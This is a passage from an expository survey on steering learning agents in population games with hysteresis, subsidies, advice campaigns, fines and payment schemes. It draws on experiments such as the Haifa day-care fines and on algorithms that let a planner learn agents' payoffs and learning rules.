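With no subsidy in place, a population that has crossed the tipping point still behaves differently from one that has not. This persistence of a new state after its cause is removed is called hysteresis. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) uses hysteresis to move a population off a wasteful technology without paying anyone to choose the better one. The method is meant for systems such as cryptocurrency mining, where no central authority could easily favour one option.

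Let $w$ be the share of the population on the wasteful technology. Each of its users earns $w-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an extra cost between 0 and 1, and each user of the efficient technology earns $1-w$. Each technology is worth more when more people use it, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the wasteful one or for everyone to use the efficient one. The tipping point is at $w=(1+\gamma)/2$.

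The agents use Q-learning. Each keeps a running score for each technology, adjusts it towards the latest payoff, and chooses a technology with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\kappa}$. The number $\kappa$ measures exploration. When it is close to zero, agents nearly always pick the technology with the higher score, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. For small learning steps, the share on the wasteful technology follows

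$$\dot w = w(1-w)\Big[\,2w-(1+\gamma)-\kappa\ln\frac{w}{1-w}\Big].$$

Without the last term, this is the replicator equation. The last term pulls the population towards an even split, more strongly as $\kappa$ rises.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.04 and everyone starts on the wasteful technology. The planner slowly raises exploration, lets the population settle at each level, and then lowers it again. The equation gives these shares on the wasteful technology:

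| Exploration $\kappa$ | On the way up | On the way back down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 12% |
| Just below 0.425 | 69% | 15% |
| Just above 0.425 | 15% | 15% |

The fall from 69% to 15% is the "catastrophe" in the title, a term from the mathematics of sudden changes in equilibria. As exploration rises, the stable state with mostly wasteful users moves down and the tipping point below it moves up. At the critical level of exploration, the two meet and disappear, leaving only the stable state with mostly efficient users.

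When the planner lowers exploration again, the old stable state and the tipping point beneath it reappear, but the population is now below that tipping point. Once exploration is back at zero, the tipping point is 52%. If 15% of the population uses the wasteful technology, that share is far below the tipping point and continues to fall to zero. Undoing the change would require moving more than half the population back to the wasteful technology.

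A planner can produce the same steady states as a rise in exploration by taxing everyone's payoff at the same rate, because behaviour depends only on the size of payoffs relative to $\kappa$. People care less about choosing well when they keep less of the reward. The tax may have to be very heavy. For example, if agents naturally explore at a level of 0.1, it must take more than 76% of payoffs to reach the critical level of 0.425. It has no effect on agents who never explore. The planner doesn't have to know $\gamma$ exactly, because Leonardos and colleagues prove that the critical level is always below one half.

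Higher exploration favours whichever state attracts the population from more starting points. Here that is the efficient technology, which is better for both its users and society. In the Stag Hunt used above, where the tipping point is exactly one half, strong exploration would leave the population evenly split, and its direction afterwards would depend on chance. In Huang and colleagues' version, where the tipping point is two thirds, the same treatment would turn a population of cooperators into one of defectors. The method is therefore suited to replacing a worse technology that survives only because people are used to it, but not to social dilemmas in which cooperating is the riskier choice.

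The theorem also relies on a large population of identical agents, a planner who waits for behaviour to settle at each step, and a cost difference that does not respond to the tax. Leonardos and colleagues show that the result still holds under limited disturbances to the learning process, and that stronger network effects lower the critical level. They leave open what happens if agents can change the cost difference in response, and suggest testing the mechanism in laboratory and field experiments.

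### Jump-starting a network

Most planners who want to establish a new technology can subsidise it. Ride-sharing companies and dating sites have done this, and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for software development to speed up adoption of a security standard for internet addresses. *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (Weber, 2016) works out how long such a subsidy must last when users differ in how much they want the service.

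A user wants the service if

$$A+e\,x>c-s,$$

where $A$ is that user's own liking for it, $e\,x$ is the value added by the share $x$ who already use it, $c$ is the regular fee and $s$ is the subsidy. Adoption then moves towards the share who currently want the service, at a speed proportional to the gap.

For example, suppose a service charges a fee of 1.2 and gives each user a network value of $1.5x$, where $x$ is the share of people who have joined. People's personal liking for the service adds a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a subsidy, nobody joins if there are no users yet. If 30% have joined, only 25% want the service at full price, so membership shrinks. If 50% have joined, 55% want it, so membership grows. The tipping point is 40%, which Weber proposes as the natural point to stop the subsidy.

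The fastest subsidy that Weber considers makes the service worthwhile for everybody. In this example it starts at 1.2, which makes the service free, and falls to 0.6 as adoption approaches 40%, because a larger network makes the service more valuable. If adoption closes the gap to the share of people who want the service at a rate of 1 per year, the subsidy lasts about six months and costs 0.087 per potential user, or about 7% of a year's fee. A gentler subsidy that keeps the share who want the service at 60% takes 13 months and costs slightly more, 0.094. The faster subsidy costs less here, but Weber finds that speed and low cost can conflict for other parameter values.

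As in the Stag Hunt, the provider should continue the subsidy until somewhat past the tipping point. The fee for existing users doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 when the subsidy ends, and the model leaves out any resentment this causes.

### Advice that only some people follow

A planner with no money can still run an advertising campaign. If everyone followed the advice, any equilibrium would be within reach, so the interesting case is one in which many people ignore it. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, study a campaign in four steps:

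1. The planner recommends an action to every player.
2. Each player independently decides, with some fixed probability, to follow the advice for a while.
3. The others settle on an equilibrium among themselves, given what the followers are doing.
4. The followers return to self-interest as well, and players keep switching to their best action until nobody gains by changing.

The number of followers the planner needs depends heavily on the game. Suppose 100 residents share the cost of a road. The road they use costs 100 a month, or 1 each. Another would cost 2 a month in total, but a resident who switched alone would pay all of it. If five residents follow advice to switch, the next to join them pays 0.33 instead of 1.05, and soon everyone has switched and pays 0.02. When the five reconsider, they have no reason to go back. Balcan and colleagues prove that in cost-sharing games of this type,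 if any constant share of players follows the advice, the expected cost stays within a factor of the optimum that grows only logarithmically with the number of players and is inversely proportional to the share who follow. Without advice, the cost can exceed the optimum by a factor proportional to the number of players.

Party affiliation games, in which players want to match some of their neighbours and differ from others, have a sharp threshold at half the players. If players have enough neighbours, a campaign that reaches less than half of the players achieves almost nothing in the worst case, while one that reaches more than half leads to a nearly optimal result. The Stag Hunt has the same threshold because hunting stag is worthwhile only if more than half of the other players do it.

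Balcan and colleagues show that in a game where each job picks a machine to run on, the result can still be arbitrarily worse than the optimum when all but two of the jobs follow the advice. This can happen when some machines suit a job far better than others. Two jobs can each occupy the machine that suits the other, and neither gains by moving alone because the better machine is busy.

Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information*, found another class of games in which a small share of followers is enough. Suppose a central town has roads to 99 others. Each town can open a shelter at a cost slightly below 1, or go without and lose 1 for every road with no shelter at either end. One shelter in the centre would cover every road, but the towns can get stuck with shelters in all 99 outer towns and none in the centre.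 The planner advises the centre to open a shelter and the others to close theirs. Once one outer town closes its shelter, the centre is better off opening one, even if it ignored the advice, and then the remaining outer towns can close theirs. If each town follows the advice with a probability of 10%, the chance that no outer town does is about 3 in 100,000.

Real people may try out the advice and compare it with their own judgement before deciding whether to follow it. *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) introduced models of this behaviour, and the 2018 work extends its guarantees to one of them. Advice does not change what anyone earns from a given outcome in any of these models, so even a campaign that everyone followed would not produce lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

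### Changing prices or removing options

Subsidies work in these models because agents respond to a better payoff. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) make a more pessimistic assumption, which they call status-quo inertia, that people stay in the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after an intervention. They conclude that taxes and subsidies often fail, as does adding a better option beside the old one. Removing or replacing the old option can succeed because it makes the old equilibrium impossible.

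In their example, two players each choose between an old and a new action. Each gets 3 if both choose the old one and 5 if both choose the new one. If they differ, the player who chose the new action gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose both currently choose the old action. With a subsidy of 1 for the new action, a player who switches alone gets 2 instead of 3, so both choosing the old action is still an equilibrium, and under status-quo inertia the players stay there. A ban on the old action forces both players to choose the new one.

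But Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues acknowledge that a subsidy above 2 would also destroy the old equilibrium. The subsidy must exceed fear, which is 2 in this game, as in the earlier condition for starting from zero. So their argument is only against small price changes. In practice, a ban is often a penalty so large that nobody chooses to pay it, so the two kinds of intervention differ partly in degree.

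Their assumption also implies that the effect of a temporary intervention can last. Once a large subsidy or a ban has moved both players to the new action, the planner can withdraw it, because the new equilibrium is now the status quo. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a ban on defection has to be permanent for the same reason that a subsidy does.

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues illustrate the theory with cases from business and war, but do not present them as tests. Windows Phone added a third option to a market built around two others and failed to displace them. The payment service Zelle was also a new option, but it did better because banks built it into apps their customers already used. Removing options can do harm, as when Intel's rebates and purchasing terms reduced competition by making it difficult for some computer makers to buy from its rival AMD.

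The assumption is harder to reconcile with the uniform tax in the hysteresis model. Taking the same fraction of every payoff leaves all Nash equilibria in place, so under status-quo inertia the tax should have no effect, but Leonardos and colleagues predict a permanent change. An experiment can test whether people ever leave an equilibrium that remains available.

### A bonus that came and went

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, ran such an experiment with students in Barcelona and Cleveland. Groups of four played "employees" of a firm for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task, and employee $i$ earned

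$$200-5E_i+B\,\min_j E_j ,$$

where $E_i$ is the employee's own effort, $\min_j E_j$ is the lowest effort in the group and $B$ is the bonus rate. Extra effort is therefore wasted unless everyone makes it, and any effort level that all four share is an equilibrium.

The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. At that rate, an employee in a group at zero should move to 10 hours only if each of the others is at least 94% likely to do the same, assuming they decide independently. By round 10, 45 of the 58 groups had a minimum effort of zero. Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups. Even at a rate of 14, the required probability is 71%, and zero effort by everyone is still an equilibrium.

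Even so, of the 38 groups with a minimum effort of zero when their bonus went up, 27 had risen above zero by round 20, and in 15 of those all four employees chose the full 40 hours. Some of the 38 had not completely settled at zero, since a few members were still trying higher effort. But minimum effort did not rise in the groups whose bonus stayed at 6, so pausing and starting again does not alone explain the improvement. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of status-quo inertia.

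The results also fit the tipping-point calculation poorly, because larger bonuses did not work better. Among groups that had been at zero, 7 of 24 reached full effort with a bonus rate of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with the smaller increases. Brandts and Cooper think the increase acted mainly as a simultaneous signal to all four employees that it was time to try again. Groups did better when more of their members raised their effort sharply in response. Several standard learning models, including one with forward-looking players, failed to reproduce the strong response to the bonus. Simulated players who did not respond at first tended to keep choosing low effort and pulled their group back down, whereas real participants in that position often raised their effort in later rounds. A modest, well-publicised incentive may therefore be enough for small groups whose members can see one another's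 choices.

For rounds 21 to 30, Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus in some of the groups that had been receiving 14. Average minimum effort rose when they cut the bonus to 10. It fell sharply when they cut the bonus back to 6, but stayed above its original level. Eight of the ten groups cut to 6 had minimum effort above zero before the cut, and four of those eight kept their gains. In the other four, one or more employees reduced their effort, others followed, and the group ended up lower. Some groups recovered from a similar dip because their remaining members kept their effort steady.

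Brandts and Cooper write in the abstract of the 2006 version that reductions in incentives "have little effect on behavior". That describes the partial cut better than the full one, after which a group that had improved had about an even chance of keeping its gains. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reducing an incentive in stages is safer than removing it at once.

Raising the bonus later made it slightly less effective. Some groups spent 20 rounds at the low rate before their bonus rose to 14. They responded as strongly at first as groups that had waited 10 rounds, but the employees who raised their effort gave up sooner when others did not join them.

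### A fine with lasting effects

A temporary intervention can also leave behaviour worse than before. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. After observing for four weeks, they introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine ended after 12 weeks.

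The weekly counts give these averages for the number of late pick-ups per centre:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, start of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 13–16, end of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and barely changed when the fine ended. In the payoff models of the earlier sections, a fine can only make an action less attractive, so something other than the fine must have changed.

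Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. The small fine would have led them to expect nothing worse, and cancelling it would not have changed that expectation. Parents may also have seen the teacher who waited with their child as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy. They might then have continued to see it that way when the price dropped to zero.

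The centres may also have had two equilibria. If a teacher has to stay late anyway, one more late parent causes little extra trouble, so lateness can sustain itself once it is common. This would explain why removing the fine did not reduce lateness, but not why a fine would increase it. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot settle the matter, and they expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

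The study is a warning to planners who intend to try a small penalty and withdraw it if it fails. Agents learn from the penalty, including how little the planner is prepared to do, and the planner cannot easily make them forget. It is less clear how long such an effect lasts, because Gneezy and Rustichini followed the centres for only four weeks after the fine ended.

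## What the planner must observe and learn

The day-care fines affected parents' behaviour even after the centres withdrew them. Past payments also affect how learning agents behave. This makes it harder for a planner to learn what its agents want, because it has to work out their payoffs from behaviour that its own earlier payments have shaped.

### Why a simple test gives the wrong answer

Suppose an agent earns 0.4 more from action A than from action B. The planner doesn't know this figure, so it starts by paying nothing for B and raises the payment by 0.1 every 100 rounds until the agent switches.

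An agent that cared only about current payoffs would switch when the payment passed 0.4, but a learner using multiplicative weights compares total past payoffs. By the time the payment reaches 0.4, A's total is 100 ahead, and the higher payments only gradually erase this lead. It disappears at the end of the 100 rounds at 0.8, so the planner concludes that the gap is 0.8, twice its true size. Spending longer at each step doesn't help, because the lead grows in proportion.

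Starting with a high payment produces the opposite error. If the planner pays 1 for B for 100 rounds, B builds up a lead of 60 over A. When the payment drops to 0.2, the agent keeps preferring B for another 300 rounds, although A is now better.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that, with no-regret learners in general, the planner can also go many rounds without learning anything from an agent's behaviour. An agent that adapts well to changing payments can earn more than it would have by repeating any single action, which makes its regret negative. If its regret is −1,000, it can ignore the payments for roughly the next 1,000 rounds and still count as a no-regret learner.

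### Playing against the agent

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* solves this by having the planner play a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus the payment, and the planner chooses payments to minimise that total. Each payment must be between 0 and 2, and the payments must average 1 across the actions, so the planner can't set them all to zero.

After each round, the planner slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent has just taken and raises the others. Its best strategy is to make every action worth the same in total, because the agent would take advantage of any action worth more. In the example, the planner does this by paying 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the difference of 0.4 is the value it wanted to find.

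The payments in any one round may be far from these values, but their averages converge to them. To see why, let $u_a$ be the agent's payoff for action $a$, measured so that its payoffs add up to zero across the actions, and let $\bar p_a$ be the average payment offered for that action over $T$ rounds. The agent's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, so no single action would have earned it more than that above its actual total. The planner also uses a no-regret algorithm, with regret $R_0$. It could have offered $1-u_a$ for each action in every round, which would have given the agent exactly 1 per round, so the agent's actual total is at most $T+R_0$. Combining the two limits gives, for every action,

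$$u_a+\bar p_a-1\;\le\;\frac{R_0+C\sqrt{T}}{T}.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero across the actions, so none of them can be far below zero, and the average payment for an action must be close to 1 minus the agent's payoff. With two actions, and regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$ on each side, both estimates are within 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. The agent's slow reactions do not spoil the estimates because the calculation uses its total over the whole run, not the moment it switches.

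The planner needs to observe only the agent's actions, and the agent can use any no-regret algorithm. With $m$ actions, the number of rounds needed to reach precision $\varepsilon$ grows as $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$.

### Separating the agents with signals

With several agents, each agent's payoffs depend on what the others do. The planner therefore studies one agent at a time while fixing the others' actions. It tells each of the others which action to take and pays them 2 for obeying, which makes obeying better than any alternative by at least 1. The planner sends a special signal to the agent under study and plays the zero-sum game against that agent. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.

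In a game with two players and two actions, this takes four runs. For each player, one run measures greed and another measures fear.

The signals work because Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that each agent has low regret separately over the rounds with each signal. Without the signals, the last agent could reach its turn with a large negative regret and behave arbitrarily for about as long as all the previous runs combined.

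If $M$ is the number of possible outcomes and each agent has a few actions, the number of rounds proven to be enough grows roughly as $M^3/\varepsilon^2$. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million possible outcomes and more than ten million payoff differences to learn. If agents always choose definite actions, each round reveals at most 20 bits of information, so even a very rough estimate takes over half a million rounds. Greater precision also takes more rounds, because an agent whose regret is below its allowed limit can behave as if its payoffs were slightly different. With $C=1$ and a precision of 0.01, the planner needs at least 2,500 rounds, however few agents there are.

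Learning can be expensive as well as slow. In one example, an extra agent can shut down the game for everyone else and earns 1 for doing so. The planner has to pay this agent at least 1 in every round in which it wants to learn about the others.

Even with unlimited time, a planner can learn from agents' actions only how much each agent gains by switching, not how much it benefits from what others do. Subtracting 3 from each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player cooperates leaves greed and fear at 1, so the players behave exactly as before. But mutual defection now gives each of them 1, and mutual cooperation gives 0. A planner who sees only actions cannot tell this game from the original, so it needs another source of information to know which outcome is better and whether to promote cooperation at all.

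### When permanent payments are worth their cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore give the planner its own measure of how good each outcome is. They also drop the requirement that average payments shrink to zero, so the planner can keep paying as long as the improvement is worth more than the payments.

Their target is a correlated equilibrium with payments. The planner draws a combination of actions $a$ at random from a distribution $\mu$, privately recommends to each agent its part, and promises payments. No agent can gain on average by disobeying a recommendation if the others obey theirs. If $U_0(a)$ is the value of the outcome to the planner and $P_i(a)$ is what it pays agent $i$ when everyone obeys, the planner's average result is

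$$F=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[U_0(a)-\sum_i P_i(a)\Big].$$

Suppose the planner values the players' combined payoff and counts its own spending equally against it. Four ways of arranging play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken give these results, after the smallest payments that make players obey:

| What the planner recommends | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 4 | 5 |
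| One cooperates and the other defects | 3 | 5.5 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 0 |
| Both cooperate half the time; otherwise one, chosen at random, defects | 3.5 | 5.75 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner does best to pay for mutual cooperation forever. In Chicken, it does best to randomize its advice to the players, which costs nothing. A player told to cooperate knows there is a two-thirds chance that the other was told the same, and at those odds cooperating and defecting earn the same on average. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so defecting earns more. Paying for more mutual cooperation would cost more than it added.

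Payments that depend on the recommendation can be cheaper than payments that depend only on actions. In one example, the planner occasionally needs a player to take an action that is bad for that player. If it paid every time the player took the action, the player would also take it at other times to collect the money. The planner avoids this by paying for the action only when it has recommended it.

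Let $F^*$ be the highest value of $F$ that any correlated equilibrium with payments achieves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the best average result $V(T)$ a planner can guarantee over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$F^*-\frac{c_1}{T^{1/4}}\;\le\;V(T)\;\le\;F^*+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the size of the game. The upper bound applies even to a planner who knows all the payoffs from the start. It comes from agents with no swap regret, whose average play under any sequence of payments is close to a correlated equilibrium with payments.

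A planner that starts without knowing the payoffs can achieve the lower bound. It first learns the payoffs, then computes the best equilibrium by linear programming, and steers the agents there with the same kind of bonus and promise used when the payoffs are known. The bonus also has to cover possible errors in the estimated payoffs. Each learning run lasts about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, so in a two-player game with two actions per player, four runs would take about 4% of a million rounds.

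The result falls short of $F^*$ by an amount that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as the general method for steering with known payoffs. Not knowing the payoffs therefore affects only the constants, but these may be enormous when there are many agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a planner could save time by steering without learning every payoff.

### Tracking beliefs about how agents learn

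Huang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the planner knows the payoffs but not how the agents learn. The planner has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct. The agents are Markovian, meaning that their next behaviour depends only on their present behaviour and current rewards, possibly with some randomness. Multiplicative weights is Markovian because a learner's current probabilities already reflect all its past payoffs. Huang and colleagues' planner can usually see those probabilities, so it does not have to wait for a switch. In the simple test, it would see the probability of B start to rise as soon as the payment passed 0.4.

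The planner can practise on simulations of every rule on the list as often as it likes, but it has only one attempt with the real agents. Before that attempt, it looks for the strategy with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\beta\,G_k-S_k\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of rules on the list. If rule $k$ is correct, $G_k$ is how well the planner expects the agents' final behaviour to meet its goal, and $S_k$ is what it expects to spend in total. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of the goal compared with spending.

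The objective averages over rules, but it also gives some worst-case protection. With two rules, the steering gap under either one can be at most twice the average. Huang and colleagues prove that if some strategy can make the gap small enough under every rule, a large enough $\beta$ makes the planner choose a strategy with a small gap under every rule. No other strategy can then reduce the gap or the cost under one rule without increasing another gap or cost. The proof requires a very large $\beta$, though. For a two-player game with 500 steps, two rules, payments up to 10 and an allowance of 0.01 in the gap, $\beta$ would have to be 2 million. In their experiments, values of 20 and 70 were enough.

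The planner can infer which rule the agents follow only from their earlier reactions, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If there are only a few candidate rules, the planner can replace the full history with the agents' current behaviour and the probability of each rule, which together contain everything it needs from the past.

Huang and colleagues tested this in their Stag Hunt with two rules that differ only in learning speed. At each step, the agents' learning rate varied randomly around an average of 0.7 under one rule and 1.0 under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the planner could see it. If the planner starts by giving each rule a 50% probability, seeing a rate of 1.0 once raises the probability of the faster rule to 62%. Ten observations averaging 1.0 raise it above 99%.

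They compared this planner with two others, each assuming that one of the rules was correct. A run counted as a success if the final gap was at most 0.01.

| Planner | Slow agents: success | Slow agents: cost | Fast agents: success | Fast agents: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

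When the agents were slow, the planner that assumed they were fast paid too little and usually failed. The planner that tracked beliefs avoided most of these failures, and when the agents were fast it cost 26% less than the cautious planner, which assumed slow agents. But the cautious planner was more reliable and cost only about 13% more on average over the two cases. If failure is much worse than overspending, assuming slow agents is the better choice here.

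The planner's 87% success rate is probably due more to its training, which Huang and colleagues report was unstable, than to difficulty identifying the agents. A few dozen of the 500 steps are enough to identify them.

### Exploring first, then exploiting

Tracking the probability of every rule becomes impractical when the list is long, so Huang and colleagues split the process into two stages. The planner first chooses payments that best reveal the agents' rule, then picks the rule under which their observed reactions are most likely. For the remaining steps, it acts as if that rule were certainly correct.

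The length of the list matters less than how easily the planner can tell its rules apart. If, whatever the agents are doing, some payment makes any two rules predict clearly different reactions, then the bound on the number of exploration steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Squaring the number of rules therefore at most doubles the bound.

The test for this method had ten agents, all of whom had to choose the same action for the planner to benefit. Some were "avaricious" and learned more slowly when the planner paid them more than a certain amount. Each agent could have a low threshold, a high threshold or none, which gives 59,049 possible combinations of learning rules. The planner can't distinguish an agent with a high threshold from an ordinary one until it pays more than that threshold, so it has to make some large payments purely to learn from them.

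The planner identified the agents almost perfectly after 30 steps when it chose payments to do so, but needed more than 300 steps with random payments. After exploring this way for 30 of the 500 steps, it did nearly as well as a planner that knew the rule from the start. A planner that explored randomly for 30 steps fell much further short of that benchmark.

In these experiments, the planner saw the agents' learning rates or the exact probabilities with which they chose each action. In a further experiment, two agents controlled by neural networks hunted on a three-by-three grid, and the planner saw only where they moved. It still learned to steer them from hunting hares to hunting the stag, which they did not do without payments. But it watched 256 games of 16 moves each before every change in its payments, which would take a long time with people.

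### Replanning at every step

A planner may not have a list of learning rules. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) instead fits an equation to a handful of observations. The planner, who also knows the payoffs, offers the agents small random incentives for a short time and records their behaviour and how fast it is changing.

Many polynomials would fit four or five observations, so the planner considers only those that satisfy two conditions. The probabilities of an agent's actions must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and agents must tend to move towards actions with higher payoffs. Of these polynomials, the planner chooses the one that fits the data best.

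It then uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method. At each step, the planner:

1. observes the agents' current behaviour;
2. uses the fitted equation to find the best sequence of payments over a short period ahead;
3. makes only the first of those payments;
4. observes the agents again and makes a new plan.

The planner weighs distance from the target against the size of the payments and how abruptly they change. Frequent replanning limits the harm from errors in the equation, because each new observation provides a fresh starting point. Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the predicted speed of change can put the predicted behaviour off by at most $\varepsilon t\,e^{Lt}$ after time $t$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the agents' movement is to their current position. If $L$ is 1 and the error in speed is 0.01, the prediction is off by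 at most 0.03 after one unit of time. After five units the bound is above 7, which is uninformative for a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1.

In one Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each for catching the stag together, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare is always worth 3. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The agents followed replicator dynamics and began below that tipping point, with 40% and 30% probabilities of hunting stag. After four observations, the planner steered them to the stag equilibrium. Across 100 starting points, its average final error was about 0.0002, compared with 0.66 and 0.78 for planners that used two other methods to fit the equation for the agents' dynamics. Those planners also spent more than 20 times as much.

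The method was less reliable when the payoffs varied. Across 50 randomly generated Stag Hunts, its average final error was 0.18, which is consistent with failing completely in about nine games and succeeding in the rest. The other two methods had average errors above 0.5.

Canyakmaz and colleagues explore with small random payments to keep costs down. This would not work well with the avaricious agents, who reveal their type only when the payments are large. For the planner with random exploration in that experiment, Huang and colleagues adapted this approach but used their own methods for the other steps. The comparison therefore shows the value of well-chosen exploration but does not test model predictive control.

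### Populations too large to study one by one

A planner cannot feasibly learn the payoffs of every driver in a city against every combination of the other drivers' actions. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* instead uses a mean-field game, in which agents are interchangeable and each one's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed. For example, taxi drivers might move between districts during a day and earn less where there are more taxis.

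After each day, the planner sees how all the drivers are distributed, along with the route and approximate earnings of one driver chosen at random. It does not know what the drivers earn elsewhere or where each choice will take them. A driver who heads for the airport may pick up a passenger going the other way, so the planner cannot tell in advance which distributions are possible.

The planner sets targets for drivers' choices, such as the share in each district who should head for the airport. Drivers can always meet such a target. The planner pays more for choices that too few drivers make and less for those that too many make. If drivers have no earnings of their own to consider, the payments shrink to zero as their choices approach the target.

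To choose a target, the planner keeps every explanation of drivers' movements that fits its data. It picks the target that would work best under the most favourable explanation. If the result is as good as predicted, the target is good. If not, the planner has learned that the explanation was wrong.

The planner changes its target only when its number of observations of some choice in some district has doubled. With 10 districts, 3 choices and 5 decisions a day, this happens at most about 3,000 times in a million days, so the drivers have time to respond to each target. The drivers are also assumed to have low regret over every stretch of consecutive days, not just over the whole period. Without this stronger assumption, drivers who had done well earlier could choose poorly for a long time and still have low regret overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues solved this problem with signals.

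For standard learners that adjust their behaviour gradually, the average steering gap shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. If the planner also has to learn how much it values each distribution, the gap shrinks more slowly, at about $T^{-1/6}$.

When drivers have earnings of their own, the planner estimates those earnings and compares its spending with the cost of making every choice pay the same. This baseline can be expensive. If one choice earns 0.3 and another earns 0.8, on a scale with a maximum of 1, the baseline pays 0.7 for the first and 0.2 for the second, bringing both to 1. Getting drivers to make the first choice requires only 0.5, and getting them to make the second requires nothing. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* acknowledges that cheaper baselines may exist and leaves them for future work.

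### What these methods take for granted

The four approaches need different kinds of information:

| Method | What the planner knows at the start | What it observes | What it assumes about learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Available actions and a limit on regret | Actions | Low regret for each signal |
| Huang and colleagues | Payoffs and a list of learning rules | Current behaviour, or many recent games | The true rule is on the list |
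| Canyakmaz and colleagues | Payoffs | Current behaviour and its speed of change | A smooth rule that favours better-paid actions |
| *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* | A set of possible reward functions | The population's distribution, and one agent's path and noisy rewards | Low regret over every stretch of rounds |

All of them assume that the underlying game stays the same while the planner learns about it. They also assume that a payment simply adds to an agent's payoff, but the day-care fines did not work that way. Finally, they assume that agents do not deliberately mislead the planner through their behaviour, though agents may have reason to.

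A planner with a list of rules can make serious mistakes if the true rule is not on the list. Suppose the agents in the two-speed experiment had an average learning rate of 0.5. After five observations averaging 0.5, the planner would be more than 99% sure that the average was 0.7. It would reach this certainty faster than if 0.7 were correct, because its probabilities compare only the rules on the list. It would then probably pay too little, just as the planner that assumed fast agents paid too little when it faced slow ones.

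Huang and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken gradually if the list contains a rule close to the true one, but the rule must be very close. Over 500 steps, a difference of 0.001 in the probabilities that the two rules assign to the agents' next behaviour could in theory change the result by half its maximum possible value. They suggest using neural networks to represent a much wider range of rules, but this would make their method of exploration inefficient. Their method can also handle agents that remember a few previous steps, by treating those steps as part of the current situation, but not agents with unlimited memory.

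Canyakmaz and colleagues' results also suggest that the form of the learning rule matters. Replicator dynamics is a polynomial, so their equation can match it almost exactly. Final errors were at most 0.005, even in a version of rock-paper-scissors where replicator dynamics is chaotic. For agents with a non-polynomial learning rule, the average final error was about 0.1, even with 50 observations. These agents played Matching Pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Because the games differ too, the learning rule may not be the only cause of the larger error.

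Late information can cause similar trouble. In the first Stag Hunt, a planner whose figures are 2.6 time units old can still see 40% cooperation when the share has fallen to 20%. If it always offers 0.1 more than its figures require, it offers 0.3 when it should offer 0.7. Under replicator dynamics, cooperation then falls to about 12% before the offers are large enough to reverse the decline. With current figures, cooperation would have started to recover at once.

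If the planner knows the length of the delay and how the agents learn, it can predict their current behaviour from the latest figures and the payments it has made since. Any errors in its model will make these predictions less accurate as the delay gets longer. A delay of a few rounds should matter much less to a planner that learns payoffs from averages over thousands of rounds, but such a planner is slow to detect changes.

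## The cost of intervening again and again

A planner pays both to keep its data up to date and to act on the data. If cooperation would collapse without payments, these costs recur in every round. They consist of monitoring, the incentives themselves, and payments to agents who would have cooperated anyway. Each round of penalties also does harm.

### What the planner pays for

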